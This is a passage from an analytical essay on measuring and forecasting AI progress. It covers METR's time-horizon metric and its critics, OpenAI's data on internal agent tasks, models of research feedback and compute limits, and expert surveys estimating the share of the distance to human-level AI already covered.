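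The index also may not measure a general speed-up. It responds to both compute and software, so if compute growth did not speed up, software must account for all of the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew 5× a year throughout and its software had been improving 3× a year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, software would have to improve about 34× a year. That is possible on tasks for which companies have built a lot of training data, but hard to believe for other tasks. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

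### Spending as an explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano put more weight on company spending. Patel, in *What remains scarce after AGI?*, introduces Imas as Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics and a professor at the University of Chicago. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Imas and Garicano accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more in research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

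In the standard model, progress speeds up if inputs start growing faster, even without feedback. There is some sign that they have. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8× in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, 8× a year is 1.8 times as fast as 3.2×. If research spending followed revenue and r stayed the same, that alone could eventually produce almost all the acceleration METR measured.

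But that figure is for the whole industry, and METR studied one company. Todd attributes the faster overall growth to Anthropic's larger share of the total. Anthropic's own revenue had been growing at about 10× a year all along, so it doesn't obviously explain a change at Anthropic in October 2025. Revenue is also only a rough measure of research spending, because investors fund much of that spending.

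METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter either, because a company also buys chips for experiments and for running its own AI agents. *Iron Makes Iron*, published by Hyperdimensional, mentions sceptics who think that Anthropic's progress comes from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its capabilities. This spending could also explain some of what METR attributes to AI. A company that pays for ten times as many AI agents gets more research, just as it would by hiring ten times as many people. The feedback model depends on how much more research each dollar buys because the software has improved. Figures for Anthropic's spending on agents and experiments would help to separate the two explanations, but the public version of the report does not include them.

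Both accounts can be right about the past year, but they differ about what would happen if budgets stopped growing. Much of the acceleration would continue for a while if METR's attribution is correct, whereas progress would begin to slow almost at once if spending is the main cause.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers might simply end up waiting for chips. Economists often describe this with a formula in which experiment compute, K, and researchers' thinking, L, each start at 1:

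**R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily thinking and compute can replace each other. If ρ is −0.4 and compute stays fixed, ten times as much thinking multiplies research effort by 2.4, and no amount of thinking can multiply it by more than 5.7. If ρ is close to 0, ten times as much thinking multiplies effort by 3.2, and there is no ceiling. Runaway acceleration without more chips is therefore possible in the second case but not the first.

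There are two good objections to the ceiling on gains from faster thinking. First, it depends on an arbitrary starting point. If a company had today's chips but its researchers all thought a thousand times more slowly than real ones, the same formula would imply that faster thinking could increase its research effort at most 5.7-fold. Yet bringing those researchers up to normal human speed would surely achieve far more. Second, better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can predict which ideas will fail, test more ideas in small models, and stop a bad run early.

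The second reply is only partly right, because some gains grow or shrink with scale, so a small test can mislead. METR saw no sign that experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms would seriously slow Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that assessment, which had changed several times as it received new information. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the assessment.

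### Harder ideas

A larger β would also slow progress, and AI may change how quickly ideas run out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks that AI research, like mathematics, still has many easy gains for a researcher with great persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving famous open problems three years later. Patel expects a similar leap in AI research because results there can also be checked.

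The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, whereas checking a new training method may require a compute-intensive training run. AI has had real successes on research problems with a clear score, such as training a small model as quickly as possible. But METR (2026) warned in July that people mostly report the successes, and that it is difficult to compare AI's contribution with the human effort involved. Generating many ideas with little effort would also use up the easy gains sooner. In the equation, an AI that finds ideas ten times as fast has a larger R, but β still determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

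### Dividing the work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. Adding a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team doing the same research only repeats the first team's discovery. Adding teams speeds up research only if somebody can divide the work into separate pieces and combine the results.

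One of Trammell's examples is a robot factory. Engineers have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times, before the factory produces more. Without an accurate simulator that allows many tests at once, adding engineers cannot eliminate the time those steps take. Trammell therefore treats the technology for dividing research as a separate input. Until that technology improves, a project can use only a limited amount of effort.

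Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, illustrates the limit on speeding up research by adding workers. If people can divide nine-tenths of a project among themselves but have to do the last tenth in sequence, the project can go at most ten times as fast, however many people work on it. This is a harsher restriction than a λ below 1. With λ at 0.5, for example, a million times as much effort still produces a thousand times the growth rate.

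Faster workers are one way around Trammell's limit. Patel says that AIs already work at about ten times human speed and can work around the clock, so each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. That shortens the thinking and coding steps, even when they must happen in order, but not a month-long training run. Better tools could also raise the limit, as a good simulator would in the robot factory, and AI might help build them. The limit is therefore a stronger argument for a delay than for a permanent stop, although Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises Trammell as arguing that the constraints could even prevent a singularity.

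### A constant, rising or falling rate

The case for a constant exponential rests mainly on public measurements. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, and Noahpinion describes the index as showing steady, rapid improvement. Epoch AI also looked for earlier accelerations in four measures of capability. A single straight line was the best fit for one of the four, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

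The other three measures sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models. Several things changed in those months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. The speedup is good evidence that the rate can change, but its cause is uncertain, because a new training method can steepen a trend without AI doing any of the research. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson lists similar readings of METR's result: a one-time jump, training aimed at the metrics, or a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning.

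METR's data best support the view that progress at Anthropic accelerated over the past year on tasks that are easy to check. The estimated rate doubled, and even the bottom of the confidence interval is a 50% increase. The evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is weaker, and there is no comparable investigation of another company. METR's result also doesn't show that the rate will keep rising, since a feedback loop of strength 0.5 would double the rate once and then hold it there.

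None of these measurements shows a slowdown, and the case for expecting one depends on what happens to the inputs. Hanson says that AI companies' revenue has plateaued far below the level needed to justify their spending, and that many people fear a market crash and big cuts in AI development. If he is right, the standard model predicts slower progress unless AI's own contribution grows quickly enough to replace the lost spending. METR looked for bottlenecks only 12 months ahead, so any forecast that extends these rates past late 2027 relies on assumptions about r, s and future budgets.

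## Task length as a measure of difficulty

Because benchmark scores stop at 100%, forecasters often use the time horizon, which measures difficulty in hours of human work. An AI's time horizon is the time people need to complete tasks on which its fitted success rate equals a set level, usually 50% or 80%. Hours have a true zero and no upper limit, and most people have some idea how an hour's work differs from a month's. The scale is useful only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI.

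A two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work unattended for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go.

### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are tiny steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Ninety-seven are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a script that does the conversion. The other seven are machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours. A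 computer can score all 170 tasks.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. This mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. For the 21 tasks without timed attempts, METR used its researchers' estimates.

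The researchers ran each AI model about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, a run succeeded if it reached a threshold chosen to represent human performance.

### Turning successes into hours

The next step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its success rate to human time:

**chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))**

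Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, turns any number into a percentage. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

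Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the model's results most likely, and finds h = 1 hour and β = 0.6.

| Human time | Tasks solved | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 10 | 23% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 8% |

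On the same curve, σ reaches 80% when the number inside the brackets is about 1.39. Since 1.39 / 0.6 is 2.3, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below one hour, or 12 minutes. A 99% horizon would be 7.7 doublings below one hour, or 18 seconds. No task in the example is nearly that short, so the 18-second figure depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Real models gave similar results. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a long task were a chain of equal steps with the same chance of failure at each, the ratio would be only 3.1. The larger gap suggests that tasks of the same length also differ a good deal in how hard they are for AI.

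### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, an increase of almost 12 doublings. On the fitted line, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. If the 50% trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

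They could already see that o3 lay above the trend line, and the trend since 2024 has been faster. How much faster depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite with a larger one, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Changing the tasks therefore shortened any forecast timeline based on that rate by almost a fifth.

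METR published its next large revision on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tested models on a new suite and reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. The new doubling time is also a little shorter than the 4 and 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland had adopted earlier in the year.

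The new suite includes more open-ended work, and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The models did worse on the open-ended work that calls for judgement. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers found clearly useful, and that models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

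This is probably because reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when feedback is slow or unclear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction and finds out a year later whether it was good. The 3.6-month figure is therefore best read as a rate for work with quick, clear feedback. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's finding about Anthropic also rests on well-specified tests.

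METR's choice of an exponential has reasonable support, at least for the past. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

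### Near the top of the suite

METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the latest rate.

Suppose a much stronger model attempts the made-up task suite and solves all ten 3.75-minute tasks, all ten 15-minute tasks, nine of the one-hour tasks and eight of the four-hour tasks. Its horizon then depends heavily on the four-hour tasks.

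| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 23 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 39 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 93 hours |

Two more successes quadruple the stronger model's estimated horizon. For the weaker model in the earlier example, one more success on a 16-hour task would raise the horizon only from 60 minutes to about 70, because its 50% point lies in the middle of the suite, with plenty of tasks on both sides. The stronger model's 50% point lies beyond the longest task, so estimating it requires extending the curve, and a slight change in the slope moves it a long way.

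This also explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it. METR calculates its intervals by drawing thousands of random samples from its tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each one. Every sample contains many medium-length tasks that the model solved, which keep the horizon from falling very low. Only failures on long tasks keep it from rising, so a sample with few such failures gives a very long horizon.

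The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks, like those in the November suite, are the obvious remedy, but people have to estimate the length of many of them because timing several experts on a task that lasts for weeks would be slow and expensive.

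Errors in the recorded lengths also distort the curve. If METR records a four-hour task as a 16-hour one, a model that solves it seems to do well on very long tasks. Other mistakes make short tasks look harder than they are. Together these errors flatten the curve, which raises the best models' 50% horizons and lowers their 80% horizons. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting the errors would lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. It could not rule out a 60% reduction in the 50% horizons, or no change in either.

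A 30% reduction is only half a doubling, or two months of progress at the latest rate. METR has always had more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the error largely cancels in comparisons between models.

### Human time and difficulty

The main evidence that the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty for AI is that models fail more often as tasks get longer. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of human time explained about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate. A longer task usually has more steps, and a model has to notice its mistakes and recover from them. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in 2 of 32,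 though it was also failing on harder tasks.

For a single model, task length is a much rougher guide. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company would have learned little from the horizon about whether GPT-5 could do a particular two-hour job.

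A task's length also depends on whose time METR measures. In a small experiment with fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what their time horizons would predict from the contractors' times, but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An experienced employee might finish it in 10 or 20 minutes.

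Timing the wrong people has little effect on the estimated growth rate if it overstates the length of every task by the same factor, but a large effect if the factor varies with task length. For example, if the measured times are eight times too short for easy tasks but correct for hard ones, models that progress from the easy tasks to the hard ones will appear to gain three more doublings than they did.

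Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose lengths are estimates of how long engineers who know the code would take. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. They suspect that the estimates understate how long contractors would need, especially for the easier problems. The way people estimate task lengths can affect the doubling time, though less than it affects the level of the horizon.

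More hours do not always mean more difficulty. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them in parallel. Its long tasks are supposed to resemble debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem. That rule is sensible for software, but many long projects contain both kinds of work. A year spent writing a history of a war includes a lot of reading that several researchers could share, but someone also has to keep the book's argument coherent.

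### Witkin, Marcus and Davis

Nathan Witkin thinks the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, he objects that METR's timings come from a very small and biased group of people, many of them close to METR's circles. The numbers are small. METR had 286 successful attempts at tasks of a minute or more, which is between three and four for each task it timed. About half of all attempts at these tasks failed.

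These weaknesses could push the estimates either way. METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people it hired were new to each task, and this makes AI look better. Counting only successful attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because slow people are more likely to give up and drop out of the average. Neither problem easily explains a trend that runs from two seconds to many hours. Even a tenfold error in every task's length would amount to only 3.3 of the 12 doublings that Kwa and colleagues observed.

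Witkin's criticism of the tasks themselves is stronger. He draws on the paper's own list of how they differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. In real work, by contrast, an engineer who deletes a customer's database cannot start the task again.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", including whether a task was novel and whether its environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved about as quickly on them as on tidier ones, which is evidence that the trend for messy tasks has a lower level but a similar slope. This evidence covers only the range of messiness in METR's suite, where every task had an automatic score. Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable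 to maintainers, and in later work METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised the design of the measure in 2025. Marcus later responded to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon METR had put at around 16 hours, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He mainly objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because generative AI's biggest problem is reliability. He also notes that the tasks all involve software, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

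METR says that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require many very short tasks, and that even a few faulty ones would spoil the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability levels to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. This addresses how fast the horizon grows, but Marcus is mostly talking about how long it is.

The 50% and 80% horizons can also diverge for a while. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but managed only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. The ratio was almost 11, roughly double the usual one. The 80% horizon then caught up when METR added Mythos Preview less than five months after Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80%, nine times as long as Opus 4.5, although the task suite had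 changed in the meantime. Marcus was right that the suite could still measure longer horizons at 80%, which also makes the four-hour result more trustworthy than the 16-hour one.

METR mostly agrees with its critics about software. Its follow-up work found exponential growth in other fields too, but with horizons at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in one kind of work is a thousand times shorter than in coding, that work is about ten doublings behind, or three years at 3.6 months per doubling, even if both improve at the same rate. Forecasting general capability would require knowing both the current horizon for the weakest necessary skill and the horizon needed for the goal.

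Marcus adds that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and from the software around the models, rather than from scaling them up. If so, training compute alone is a weaker explanation for the trend, but this matters less for measuring difficulty, since people also use tools and METR gives its human experts much the same ones.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

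Data from AI companies can be used to test the time horizon on work that people needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention, whereas METR's agents work without such help.

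A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, it rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The results also varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest rate was in software engineering, the field METR's suite covers best. Task lengths may differ between these categories, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that tasks of the same length are harder. Still, the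 variation makes it hard to believe that a single time horizon could describe even one company's technical work.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses both companies' data to argue that benchmarks hugely exaggerate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and about nine minutes on Google's. He calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than the first and 41 times longer than the second. The original *AI 2027* scenario, by the AI Futures Project, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

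The benchmark horizon in these ratios is an estimate. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, more than double the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam reproduces, which is four hours for Mythos Preview. He gets the higher figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours, counting every five points as a doubling. If that conversion is off by five points, the ratio is 17 or 66 instead of 33. The four hours METR measured, on an older model, would give a ratio of 15.

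The 16-minute figure is also adjusted. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools, which makes the gap smaller. OpenAI's unadjusted percentages support a horizon of about the same size. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. METR's curve through 46% and 35% at those lengths crosses 50% at 2 hours and 13 minutes, and 80% at 16 minutes. The 16-minute result is far below the shortest task used to find it, but it suggests that Naam's treatment of the data did not create the gap.

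Much of the gap may arise because the two sides count different people's hours. OpenAI's researchers know their own code and projects, so the estimated time for one of them to do a task is much shorter than a contractor's time. METR found a 5-fold to 18-fold difference in its own small experiment. Multiplying 16 minutes by those factors gives between 80 minutes and almost five hours, which reduces the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam mentions this problem and allows a factor of up to ten for it. Nobody has timed contractors on OpenAI's tasks, so the right factor is unknown. The rest of the gap presumably reflects vague instructions, missing information and results that no automatic test can check.

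### A constant gap or a widening one

A constant gap delays a forecast but doesn't change its growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam accepts this and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

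OpenAI's November figures allow a partial check. In October its agents completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, up from 23% of tasks half as long in March. At that low level of reliability, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, regardless of the curve used. Fitting METR's curve to each month's pair of percentages gives estimates of the horizon at the usual reliability levels.

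| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On real work at OpenAI, the length of task that agents could complete with 50% success grew only moderately more slowly than on the benchmark. The length they could complete with 80% success hardly grew, which agrees with Naam. Agents improved a lot on long tasks but did not become much more reliable on short ones, so the curve of success rate against task length became flatter over those months. Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's tasks, though a later model made up the lag at 80%.

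The 80% result is sensitive to small errors, however. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time six months, so a three-point error in an AI classifier's judgement could account for most of the slowdown. Naam has better evidence than these two pairs of numbers, since OpenAI's charts show success month by month. But his comparison covers only four months, little more than one doubling at the benchmark rate.

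The tasks were also changing while OpenAI measured them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) relays the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers have learned what agents are good at, the true gains are smaller than the reported ones. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, and if tasks of the same length had become harder, the true gains would be larger. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would remove this problem.

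The difference in doubling time matters far more than the size of the gap. Going from 16 minutes to a working month at 80% reliability takes 9.3 doublings. That is less than three years at METR's 3.6 months per doubling and about four years at five months, but more than 14 years at 19 months. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show which rate is right.

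## Estimating the share of the distance already covered

Some forecasters ask experts what share of the way to human-level AI their field has covered, instead of using hours and doublings. If a field covered a tenth of the way in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it needs another 180 years. This calculation relies on an expert's judgement and needs no benchmark. But the meaning of "a tenth of the way" depends on the scale the expert has in mind, and a different scale can change the forecast from a few years to more than a century.

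### Hanson's survey

Hanson began collecting such judgements in 2012, in *AI Progress Estimate*. He had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and he guessed that the areas he knew best had moved 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in about twenty years. Until 2017 he asked experts he met at conferences and private events for the same estimate. He sought people with at least twenty years in a subfield, and he asked about each subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that areas picked in hindsight for their success wouldn't skew the results.

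The table shows most of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, with the time each subfield would still need at a constant pace.

| Subfield | Expert and year | Share covered in 20 years | Years left | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 | – |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 | Not recorded |
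| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 | None |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 | None |
| Early stages of vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not recorded |
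| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Not recorded |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and maybe many centuries. He also expected a broadly capable AI to need human-level ability in most subfields, in which case the subfields progressing slowly matter more than those progressing quickly.

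### 372 years or 36

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used Hanson's answers to estimate that human-level AI (HLAI) would arrive 372 years after 2020. It assumed that each subfield keeps its average past pace and that HLAI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies exactly this figure, because covering 5% of the distance in 20 years means 400 years in total, minus the 20 already spent and the eight between 2012 and 2020.

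AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents named their subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. Their answers implied a median of 36 years, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. Someone who had worked in a subfield for ten years and thought it had covered 20% of the distance in that time would give a similar figure.

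| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Experience explains part of the gap, though eight veterans are too few for a reliable median. The two surveys also covered different subfields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named.

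Acceleration alone could make veterans' answers imply longer waits. Imagine a subfield that stands at 10% of human level and doubles every five years. A veteran of twenty years would say it had covered 9.4% of the distance since they started, which implies another 192 years at that average rate. A researcher with five years' experience would say 5%, which implies another 90. The subfield would reach human level in less than 17 years, so both estimates would be far too long.

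In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought their subfield had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and four of the nine experts who gave Hanson an answer also saw acceleration. AI Impacts also mentions the possibility that newer researchers overestimate the progress they have seen.

The 2016 respondents gave the same median date, 2056, when AI Impacts asked them directly in how many years they expected a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. This agreement only weakly supports the method, because other ways of asking about the date produced less consistent answers.

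### Progress that compounds

Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a reply to Hanson based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI. Xu compared progress to money earning compound interest. At 10% a year, $1 takes 217 years to become $1 billion and only 24 more to become $10 billion, for a total of 241 years. An investor who reached $1 billion and assumed that a tenth of the time had passed, because $1 billion is a tenth of $10 billion, would estimate the total at 2,174 years.

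The same reasoning works if the investor measures progress in tenfold increases instead of dollars. Growing $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, so the investor is a tenth of the way there at $10. The money reaches $10 after about 24 years, and multiplying that by ten gives the correct total of about 240 years.

Xu then accepted Hanson's extrapolation for the sake of argument and derived an absurd conclusion from it. The veterans' estimated 5 to 10% progress came during two decades in which the computing power available for AI research grew about a thousandfold, so continuing at the same pace should require computing power to keep growing at that rate. If the world economy grows 3.5% a year for 372 years, spending on the largest training run can grow by a factor of about 10⁵. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys 10⁴⁸ times as much. Multiplied together,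 these give a 10⁵³-fold increase. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so human-level AI would need 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

This requirement is vastly more computation than evolution used. It even exceeds what ordinary computing, at its theoretical limit, could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Since evolution did produce human intelligence, Xu rejects the requirement. He thinks experts' sense of progress must speed up as inputs grow, with the last few multiplications of inputs accounting for most of the perceived distance. His example is chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan and 90% of the growth in brain size. Yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level.

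The argument is weaker when the starting estimate is shorter. For the 142 years implied by the veterans in the 2016 survey, Xu gets about 10⁴³ FLOP, which he calls more arguable but still extremely high. The same growth rates over 36 years give about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is not absurd, since it is only about thirty times what xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. At the recent growth rate of 5× a year, companies would reach it in late 2027 instead of 2056.

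That date is a poor forecast of general capability because many people in the 2016 survey were judging years in which the largest training runs grew much faster than Xu's two trends, so their answers imply a higher requirement. Still, the date shifts by almost three decades depending on whether "36 years" means calendar time or the growth in computing that those years would have brought.

The obvious objection to Xu's argument is that compute was not the bottleneck. Researchers may lack the ideas to build a general AI even with unlimited computing power. In that case, computing power grew alongside progress without causing most of it, and we could learn nothing about what AI needs by multiplying it over 372 years. The comparison with evolution doesn't answer this objection, because it puts no limit on how many years of research people might need.

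Someone who thinks that new ideas arrive at a rate that doesn't depend on funding could still defend a forecast of centuries. Hanson cannot easily make this argument, because he has suggested that better hardware drives better algorithms. He has also converted three centuries of AI progress into about twenty doublings of the world economy, and he expected the progress to take far less time if the economy doubled faster. That amounts to measuring distance in inputs, which is Xu's premise.

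### Language, reasoning and grasping since the survey

If progress continued at a constant pace, Cardie's answer would imply human-level language ability in 2093, and Kautz's would imply 2196. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 the maximum score for reading and writing. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes current systems as superhuman at reading text and recalling information, and says they know more languages than any person.

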